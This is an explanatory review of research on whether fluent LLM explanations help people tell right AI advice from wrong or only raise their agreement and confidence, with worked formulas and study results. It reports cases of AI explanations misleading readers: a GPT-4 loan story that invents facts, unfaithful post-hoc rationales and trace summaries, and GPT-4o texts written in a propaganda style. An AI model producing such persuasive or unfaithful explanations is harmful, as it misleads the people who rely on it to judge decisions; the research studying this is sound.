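# Do Fluent LLM Explanations Calibrate Trust in AI Decisions, or Only Make Opaque Systems Feel Understood?

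## What would it mean for an explanation to calibrate trust?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with the results. It is needed because many accurate systems are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to decision, either because the computation is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. The field's older explanations were mostly charts, lists of weights, and highlighted words or patches of an image. Large language models (LLMs), which developers train on vast amounts of text to produce fluent text, can now explain a decision in well-written prose. These explanations may help readers get better at following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, or they may only make readers more confident and quicker to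 agree.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presents an early tool of this kind. In one example, a credit model refuses a loan to a married, unemployed 27-year-old man who wants 750 Deutschmarks for his education, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes up the refusal as a short story. In the story, his overdrawn account counts most heavily against him, unemployment and small savings add to the risk, and the refusal reflects an emphasis on financial stability. The prose is smooth and most of it matches his file. But in the story he lives in his own house, while the table of facts that GPT-4 worked from lists his housing as rented. The story also treats his credit history as a risk, although the same table records that he has paid back his existing credits on time.

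A loan officer could use this paragraph to check the decision. She compares it with the file, notices the house, wonders why a clean repayment record should count against anyone, and reopens the case. Or the paragraph could make the refusal easier to accept, whether or not it was correct, because a refusal with reasons feels more considered than one without. Only in the first case does the officer get better at telling good decisions from bad ones, but she can appear to have improved in an experiment either way.

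### Three kinds of LLM explanation

The loan story describes another model's feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input feature moved a prediction. The scores were computed with SHAP; LIME is another common method. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an example of a similar refusal, in which a credit score of 580 contributes −0.35, an income of $28,000 contributes −0.25, debt contributes −0.15 and length of employment contributes +0.10. An LLM turns those four numbers into an answer for the customer who asks why the bank said no.

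In this arrangement the LLM took no part in the decision. SHAP approximates the credit model and the LLM paraphrases SHAP, so errors can enter at either step. The invented house was an error in the second step. A checker can at least compare the prose with the SHAP values. *How good is my story?* (2024) does this by having a second LLM extract the claims from each narrative so they can be compared with the SHAP table. If the table is wrong, a narrative can pass this check and still misdescribe the model. Some systems skip the table and have the LLM guess which features mattered. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tests LLMs in both roles and concludes that they are better suited to narrating attributions that an auditor can check than to replacing them.

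A chatbot that answers a question and then justifies its answer produces a different kind of explanation, in which a model gives reasons for its own decision. Like the SHAP story, this explanation is post-hoc, meaning that it comes after the decision and plays no part in making it, but there is no table of attributions to check it against. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, for example, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) took both the answer to a visual puzzle and the rationale for it from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The justification can also come from a different model than the one that decided. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek R1 answer exam problems and DeepSeek V3 argue for the answers.

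Reasoning models write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Because the trace comes first, readers easily assume it records how the model reached its answer, an interpretation Palod and colleagues warn against. Most users never see the trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary that another process writes from the trace, and this summary can omit or smooth over parts of the original.

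### The vocabulary of the experiments

Researchers who test these texts on people use a small set of terms, some of which sound alike and measure quite different things.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's attitude towards a system, usually a rating | The officer gives the system 4 out of 5 |
| Reliance | What the person does with the advice | She refuses the loan, as the system advises |
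| Overreliance | Following advice that is wrong | She refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Underreliance | Rejecting advice that is right | She lends to someone whom the system rightly flagged |
| Calibrated reliance | Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice | She upholds the sound refusals and reverses the mistaken ones |
| Discrimination | How well the person tells right advice from wrong, apart from her general readiness to accept it | She accepts sound refusals much more often than mistaken ones |
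| Error recovery | Reaching the right answer after the AI has given a wrong one | She grants the loan that the system wrongly refused |
| Complementary performance | Person and AI together are more accurate than either alone | She gets 65 cases in 100 right, the system 70, the two together 76 |
| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation is to a reader | The story about the overdrawn account strikes her as sensible |
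| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reports what produced the decision | The story blames the overdrawn account, and the account did drive the refusal |

People can trust a system more or less than they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that one person may trust a system highly merely because it tends to agree with her, while another may have little trust in a system but still have to rely on it. A rise in trust ratings is therefore poor evidence about decisions. Many of the papers they review use the term "appropriate reliance" for what the table calls calibrated reliance.

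An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Lay readers judged the SHAP stories of Martens and colleagues to be convincing interpretations of the model's prediction in 93.2% of cases. This score measures only plausibility, because the readers saw the applicant's or student's features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could not notice if a story misreported those values. The prompt had also asked GPT-4 for a plausible and fluent story. In a separate survey by the same group, which tested comprehension, 83.8% of readers given a story picked the right one-sentence summary of why an applicant got his rating, against 33.8% of those given a SHAP plot. But when the readers had to make the credit decision themselves, they agreed with the model 44.1% of the time in both formats.

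Agreeing with the model is different from being right about the applicant. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes utility from plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation has utility if it helps its user reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Calibrated reliance is a form of utility. A plausible explanation can lack it, and so can a faithful one if the reader does not know enough to spot the flaw it exposes. Researchers test faithfulness separately, and passing those tests does not show whether an explanation helps readers calibrate their reliance.

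### Why a more accurate team proves little

Take a task with two options, such as grant or refuse. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. She decides correctly when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − w).

Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a paragraph of reasons makes the officer more willing to follow the AI.

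| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Agreement with the AI, of 100 | 71 | 87 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 71 | 69 |

Without the text, she makes 56 correct acceptances and 15 correct rejections, for a total of 71 correct decisions. With it, she makes 63 correct acceptances and 6 correct rejections, for a total of 69. She agrees with the AI in 16 more cases but makes two fewer correct decisions. The AI alone gets 70 right, so the team did better than the AI without the text and does worse with it.

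The change in accuracy follows from the formula. Writing Δ for the difference that the text makes,

change in team accuracy = p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δw.

Here the net effect is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or minus two percentage points. Whether an explanation does net harm depends partly on the AI's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, it does so only if acceptance of wrong answers rises more than 7/3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. At 90%, acceptance of wrong answers would have to rise more than nine times as much.

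This means an explanation can raise accuracy through persuasion alone. An officer who cannot tell right advice from wrong might accept half of each: 35 of the 70 right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. She makes 50 correct decisions. If she then reads a text that contains no information but leads her to accept 90% of all advice, she accepts 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones and makes 66 correct decisions. Her accuracy has risen by 16 percentage points, but she still cannot tell right advice from wrong.

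People often miss this kind of gain. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten data sets from medicine, misinformation, criminal justice and other fields in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's own view, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In one of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate, barely better than chance. Taking more advice would have improved their results considerably, even if their judgement had not improved.

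So a rise in team accuracy could come from calibration or from persuasion alone. Yet Raees and Papangelis found that accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed, with eight also reporting how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure separates out the cases where the AI was wrong. Experimenters can keep persuasion alone from raising accuracy by setting p at one half, since an equal rise in a and w then cancels out. Palod and colleagues did this by showing each participant four right and four wrong answers. This makes the test less realistic, because few organisations would keep a system that errs half the time. Researchers can put the measured a and w back into the formula with a more realistic p, but only by assuming that people would treat a better system in the same way.

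In tasks with more than two options, people can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so the recovery rate has to replace 1 − w. Cohen and colleagues gave people multiple-choice logic questions from the American law-school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right on 60% of them. The group that read LLM explanations accepted 89.2% of the right answers and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or 72.5%, which matches the group's reported accuracy and is higher than the AI's alone. We can't tell from this experiment whether the group also beat unaided people, as complementary performance requires, because every group saw the AI's answers.

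### Measuring discrimination

To separate judgement from readiness to agree, researchers borrow a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise:

d′ = z(a) − z(w).

The function z converts a proportion into a standard normal score, the point on a bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she accepts a tenth of it or nearly all. In the 100-case example, the officer's ability to tell right advice from wrong, as measured by d′, falls by about half, from 0.84 without the text (0.84 − 0) to 0.44 with it (1.28 − 0.84).

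Berger and colleagues pair d′ with a response bias, c, which is minus half the sum of the same two scores. A negative c means that someone accepts readily. The officer's c goes from −0.42 to −1.06, so the text has made her readier to accept advice as well as less able to tell good advice from bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends the same pair of measures because two interfaces can produce equal accuracy while one of them changes how much evidence people need to accept something. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly splits a team's losses into those from following the AI too much or too little and those from failing to tell the cases apart.

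The example counts all 100 cases, so an officer who never looks at the advice can still score well. If she gets 80% of cases right by herself, she would "accept" 80% of the AI's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.68. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first judgement already matches the AI's, nobody can infer whether she relied on it. Berger and colleagues therefore compute both rates only from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. That is a better measure of how people handle advice, but it requires knowing or estimating what they thought beforehand. Counting all cases still works for comparing groups if an experiment randomly assigns people to see the text or not, since both groups then have the same skill on average.

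In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report figures of the stricter kind. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an LLM's answer with passages from its sources and let them revise. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also rated whether the passages supported the LLM's answer. In cases where that answer differed from their own first answer and they saw no support for it, they adopted right advice in 17 of 50 cases and wrong advice in 2 of 25. When they did see support, they adopted right advice in 93 of 121 cases and wrong advice in 15 of 23.

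The formula gives a d′ of about 0.99 for the counts without perceived support and 0.34 for those with it. Like the invented loan officer, physicians who perceived support accepted both right and wrong answers more often and were less able to tell them apart, even though the average improved. The evidence is thin, because only 48 decisions involved a wrong answer to a question the physician had initially got right. Chanda and colleagues also recorded perceived support instead of varying it, so questions on which the sources looked supportive may have differed in other ways.

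### What the text adds to the answer

In the dermatology study, every physician who saw the LLM's answer also saw its sources, another limit that Chanda and colleagues acknowledge. The gain of nearly 12 points might come from the answer, the sources, or a second attempt at the question. To measure what an explanation contributes, an experiment needs a prediction-only condition, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation, either as a separate group or at one stage of the task.

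The first experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how much this matters. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation, which was an LLM's rationale in one block of puzzles and a heat map in the other. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Comparing only the first and last stages would have shown that explained AI advice raised accuracy by almost 12 points, but not that the bare answer accounted for all of the gain. By contrast, average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

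Staged designs have a drawback because, by the time the explanation arrives, people have already committed to a judgment twice and may be reluctant to change it. Assigning people to separate groups avoids this. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each group, and one group saw only the question and the AI's answer. They also chose exam problems that participants could follow but mostly could not solve, reasoning that people who can work out the answer don't need the explanation and would make its effect harder to detect. This choice makes the explanation's effect easier to measure, but it excludes the readers who might be best at using an explanation to find a mistake.

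### Calibrated confidence is something else

"Calibrated" has an older use in forecasting, where it describes stated confidence. A system is calibrated in this sense if its answers are right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. The loan system could meet that standard perfectly by printing "70% sure" next to each of the 100 cases. The officer would then know how often the system is right, but not which 30 answers to reject. If she matched that rate by following the advice in 70 cases chosen at random, she would on average accept 49 right answers and reject 9 wrong ones. She would make 58 correct decisions, compared with 70 if she always followed the system.

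A confidence score starts to help the officer when it varies with the system's chance of being right. Suppose the system shows "90%" on 50 cases and gets 45 right, and shows "50%" on the other 50 and gets 25 right. It is as well calibrated as before and still gets 70 answers right, but now she knows which cases need more of her time. For the 50 cases marked "50%", she still has to rely on her own judgement or on the explanation. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which displaying confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

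The reader's own confidence can also be miscalibrated. In the staged puzzle experiment, it rose while accuracy stayed the same. Psychologists call a related tendency the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand how things work. An officer may sincerely report that the paragraph made the refusal clear to her, but whether it helped depends on what she does with the 30 cases that the system got wrong.

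## Why were explanations expected to help, and what did the first tests find?

Before LLMs could write explanations, researchers expected charts and highlighted words to calibrate users' reliance on AI. Users would compare the AI's reasons with what they knew about the subject. Wrong answers would tend to rest on bad reasons, so users would spot those reasons, reject the answer and work out a better one. For example, a loan officer who saw that an applicant's file number had counted heavily against him would know to recheck the decision.

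Any of these steps can fail. The officer may not read the reasons, or a mistaken refusal may rest on a reason that sounds sensible to her. She may also be right to distrust a refusal but still not know whether the applicant will repay.

### What LIME promised

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out this expectation when they introduced LIME, which computes feature attributions for any system that sorts inputs into categories. To explain why a black box labelled a film review positive, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a much simpler model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few words. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

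L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box and L measures how poorly g approximates it. π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original review. Ω penalises complicated models, because a reader would learn little from a sum of hundreds of words. The weights in g are the explanation, and they describe how f behaves near this one review. LIME never uses the review's true label, so the weights contain no direct information about whether f was right.

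The reader has to make that judgement. In the paper's main example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor knows which symptoms matter, so she can decide whether to trust the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations of single predictions on simulated users, programs that already knew which quarter of the features to distrust, and not on doctors or anyone else deciding about single cases. Their human participants judged whole models. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the students saw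 the same photographs with the patches that had influenced each prediction highlighted, three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

No comparison group took a second look without the highlights, but a second look alone seems unlikely to explain such a large shift. The result is useful to an engineer deciding whether to release a model. The loan officer has a harder problem, because her system is usually right and she has to find the cases where it is wrong.

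Ribeiro and colleagues also counted greater acceptance as a benefit, citing evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations. In another example, an image classifier mistakes an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlights the fretboard. They write that this kind of explanation "enhances trust in the classifier ...", because the classifier is using a reasonable cue. That may be a fair conclusion about the classifier as a whole, but a person who has to label this guitar is overrelying on the classifier if seeing the fretboard makes them trust the wrong label more.

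### Did explanations improve on the bare answer?

Early experiments with people looked encouraging, because people who got explained advice were more accurate than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, went back over these experiments and found no clear case in which the team also beat the AI. Three of their examples show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
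|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting the nutritional content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When an AI is this much better than its users, explanations could produce such gains just by persuading people to follow it. Bansal and colleagues therefore built a test in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on 65%. In pilot studies, people working without AI had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. The researchers paid a bonus for scores above 90% on the reviews, so workers could not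 earn it by copying the AI.

About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer with its confidence score. The rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted phrases chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a written argument of at most two sentences. A researcher condensed the arguments for correct options from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong options in the same tone. These written arguments are the closest of any explanations in these early experiments to what an LLM produces, because even wrong answers came with a competent argument.

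Teams beat both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks, with or without explanations. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score got 89% right, and those who also saw highlights for that answer got 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

Explanations for the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Overall accuracy barely changed because these effects were opposite, and partly because the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews.

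Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was wrong by 5% over the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and relied on the AI less after catching some obvious errors. If so, users caught the errors mostly through their own competence, with little help from the explanations.

Participants nevertheless liked the explained versions. On the beer reviews, one group saw a researcher's highlights, with a counterargument added when the AI was unsure. In that group, 70% said the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and confidence score. The group with explanations was not significantly more accurate.

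### Confidence scores against explanations

Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to everyone who got its answer, so their experiment measures what an explanation adds to an answer plus a confidence score. No condition showed the answer alone, which matters because the score itself affects reliance. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) measured the score's effect separately in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a first guess, saw information from the AI, and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. In half of the conditions, workers made this choice without seeing the AI's prediction.

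When workers could see the AI's confidence score, they switched to the AI more often in cases where the score was above 80%. Below that level, seeing the score made little difference. Without it, they switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. So the score calibrated their trust to the AI's confidence, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and AI errors. The workers alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI 75%. When the AI was confident, the workers had usually reached the same answer already, so switching gained little. The cases it was unsure about were also hard for people, so knowing when to doubt the AI did not help workers who had no better answer of their own.

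In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a SHAP bar chart. They hoped that a chart with no dominant bar would signal an uncertain prediction and make people more cautious. But people switched to the AI about as often when it was unsure as when it was confident, just as they had with no extra information, and accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the charts, and the study compared them with groups of the same size from the first experiment, so the result can't rule out a modest benefit.

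*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), another early experiment with a proper comparison, reports that people who saw an AI's answer were slightly more confident than people without AI, and that adding an explanation did not increase their confidence further. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues later found that confidence in their visual puzzles rose only once the explanation appeared. The tasks and explanations differ too much to attribute the change to LLM prose, but charts and highlights did not always make people more certain.

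### Counting the studies

Reviews that pool many experiments depend less on the details of any one task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

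A follow-up covers only generative AI, which includes LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allow a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The earlier review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone.

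The newer review also gives some support to explanations, since people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave them (p = 0.002). But those experiments differed from the others in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Persuasion alone can also produce this kind of gain, and the gains were larger when the AI was better at the task than the person. The agents may also have misread some papers, since humans checked only 30 at each stage.

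*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tabulates 29 results on explained AI advice from 25 papers, on tasks that include lending, bail and sepsis treatment. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In three they did, but so did teams in which people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The explanation may have made the difference in the other five. Outperforming both the person and the AI, called complementary performance, is a demanding test, and an explanation that fails it could still improve on an answer alone. Fok and Weld acknowledge that some studies found such improvements, but the AI in those studies was far better than the people, so the explanations could have helped by persuading people to follow it.

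### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld think explanations helped in the five successes because they made checking the AI's answer much easier than finding it. They argue that a person facing a single case needs to know whether that answer is right. If she can't check it, she can accept it on faith, ignore it or do the whole task herself, and none of these makes the two perform better together than either would alone. Most explanations instead report what influenced the model, which rarely settles whether the answer is correct.

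If an AI reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, even though finding the path may take a long search. The same is true of some problems in computer science, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take exponentially long, but checking one takes a single look at each connection.

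Highlighted text can work in the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer at once. Question answering from Wikipedia is one of the five successes in the table, and it is an early positive result for highlighting outside puzzles. Highlighting fails on a film review that praises the special effects at the start and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and the user has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

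Fok and Weld also calculate how much a checkable explanation could improve a person's accuracy, even when the AI is usually wrong. In their example, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. A person who gets 80% right alone would accept the AI's correct answers and classify the rest herself, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Someone who gets 50% right alone would reach 55%.

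On this view, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. An explanation can misreport how the AI reached its answer and still contain a proof that the reader can check, while an exact account of the AI's computation may give her nothing to check. By contrast, critics commonly blame the early failures on how poorly post-hoc methods approximate the model, and some, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, therefore call for models that people can understand directly. Fok and Weld reply that, in the experiments they know of, replacing post-hoc explanations with understandable models made no significant difference to people's decisions.

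Their argument also raises a problem for the usual definition of calibrated reliance. An AI may refuse two loan applicants with identical files, only one of whom would have repaid. The definition requires the loan officer to reverse that applicant's refusal and uphold the other, although she cannot tell them apart. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge her by whether she follows the AI or her own judgment according to which is more likely to be right, given what she can know. Measures such as overreliance remain useful for comparing randomly assigned groups, because both groups face the same unavoidable errors, but nobody should expect an explanation to eliminate overreliance in lending.

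The evidence for the theory is weaker than the table makes it look. Every explanation that Fok and Weld class as checkable produced complementary performance, and none of the others clearly did. But they classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they count written arguments about logic questions as uncheckable but interactive arguments about other multiple-choice questions as checkable. The theory would deserve more confidence if it had predicted which explanations would work before anyone ran the experiments.

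A possible counterexample is a doctor who sees that a lung-cancer model based its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. She has good reason to set the diagnosis aside, although she has not learned whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help when the flaw is this glaring, but they expect such cases to be rare, because an AI often makes mistakes for credible reasons and sometimes reaches the right answer for a bad one. In either case, a user who judges the answer by its reasons will misjudge it. Even a user who correctly rejects an answer still has to solve the whole problem herself.

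### Is checking worth the effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest that people weigh, often without noticing, the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. Going along with the AI takes almost no effort, so many people will not check an explanation if doing so takes as much work as the task itself, as the researchers think it did in most earlier experiments. Overreliance should fall when checking takes less effort than the alternatives or when a correct answer is worth more.

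Researchers tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 online workers in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the right one 80% of the time. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people who saw the route could spot the mistake by checking it. Explanations from real systems don't always reveal mistakes, and the researchers say they used these ideal explanations on purpose.

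The highlights reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes, and people also got more of those mazes right. There was no reduction in easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly by themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too, but did not find one.

Another group received the same routes in words, as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". Overreliance was lower with highlights than with written directions on both medium and hard mazes, and the written directions were no better than no explanation. Both formats gave the same information, but people reading the list had to trace each move on the maze to discover that the route hit a wall. The paper reports these effects as coefficients from a statistical model, not as percentage points.

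This comparison is the most relevant to LLM explanations, though it does not show that prose is useless. A long list of moves is tedious to read, whereas an LLM can write a paragraph that takes seconds to read. But a paragraph that is easy to read may still be hard to check. The officer can quickly read the story about the overdrawn account, but she still has to go through the file to see whether it is accurate.

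Making the flaw more obvious reduced overreliance further. When the highlighted route turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people were tested, and each saw three wrong answers, but the result suggests that people reject advice once they can see that it is wrong. In a study of 114 people on hard mazes, overreliance was also lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

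The last study measured how much people valued explanations by offering them more pay to work without them. They gave up more pay to keep the highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlights than for written directions. As the cost-benefit account predicts, people generally valued explanations most in the conditions where explanations had reduced overreliance. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques whose output is much easier to check than the task is to do, and suggested building some.

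Mazes are low-stakes puzzles with one correct answer, and some participants enjoyed them. Professionals may judge differently how much effort an explanation is worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that someone had validated the tool. Designers can also make blind agreement take more effort by forcing users to think before they see the advice.

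Under both accounts, explanations should help most when a task is hard and its answer is easy to check, so the loan office would be a better test of the difference than the maze results. If officers overrely because checking isn't worth the effort, giving them more time per file or penalizing mistaken refusals should help, even if the explanations stay the same. If they overrely because nothing in the explanation can show whether an applicant will repay, these changes may make them more careful about errors in the file, like the invented house, but will do little to help them judge refusals in which every stated fact is correct.

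## Do LLM explanations make people's decisions more accurate?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an LLM's explanation helps people more than its prediction alone. The two tasks were to guess from census data whether someone earns a high income, and from a school record whether a student will pass a course. People doing these tasks are much like a loan officer who has a table of facts about an applicant but can't look up whether he will repay.

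The researchers recruited 320 people through Prolific, a paid-study website. Half judged whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year, and half judged whether a student would pass. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the predictions, which were right in about 72 to 76% of the income cases and 67 to 69% of the student cases. In each task, 40 people saw only the table of facts and the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also read an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

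Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). The explanations also had no clear effect on how closely people's confidence tracked their accuracy. But people followed the AI significantly more often when they read neutral text than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase for mildly persuasive text was not quite significant, and extremely persuasive text did not significantly increase reliance.

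Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. With an explanation, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The accuracy result rules out a large benefit or harm, but not a small one. Suppose the explanations only persuaded people, making them five percentage points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or two points. That rise would be hard to detect because, by a rough calculation, chance alone could produce differences of about three points between groups of 80 people making 20 decisions each.

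One of the neutral explanations suggests why the text didn't help more. It concerns a 28-year-old executive with a college degree and about $32,000 in capital gains, who works 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicts that she earns more than $108,000. Its explanation lists her job, degree and capital gains, all already in the table. Her short working week counts against the prediction, but GPT-4o discounts it, noting that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. Readers can confirm her hours from the table, but not whether she gets a bonus.

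### Why didn't the most persuasive text persuade most?

Marusich and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the AI more as the text became more persuasive. For the extreme version, they asked GPT-4o to write in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". It described the executive as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph" and as a shining example of success in modern America. A similar text about a student expected to pass ends with the claim that any suggestion otherwise is a baseless attack.

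Software that detects persuasive language scored the extreme texts as more persuasive than the neutral ones, but it measures only how a text is written, and readers may still find the text unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues suggest that readers did find the extreme texts unconvincing. They also acknowledge that these texts used exaggerated and manipulative language, so the extreme condition didn't test persuasion alone. Readers who expect an analysis have good reason to be suspicious of such language. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme texts, which would fit with suspicion, although the times varied widely.

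Only the neutral text significantly increased reliance. It came from a plain request for an explanation, as an ordinary user might make, and although its tone was neutral, it argued for only one answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that readers can resist a persuasive LLM. The mildly persuasive text may also have made readers less likely to be more accurate than the AI. Of its readers, 22.5% were more accurate, compared with 30.0% of people who saw only the prediction and 31.2% of those who read the neutral text, but these differences were not statistically significant.

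### Accepting right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* to compare right and wrong AI answers. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant got help from "Theta", a fictional AI that got half the questions right. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants saw each format once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and never learned which answers were right.

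The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance. They had ChatGPT argue for the right answer and, separately, for the wrong one. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them to be real, relevant and generally accurate. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

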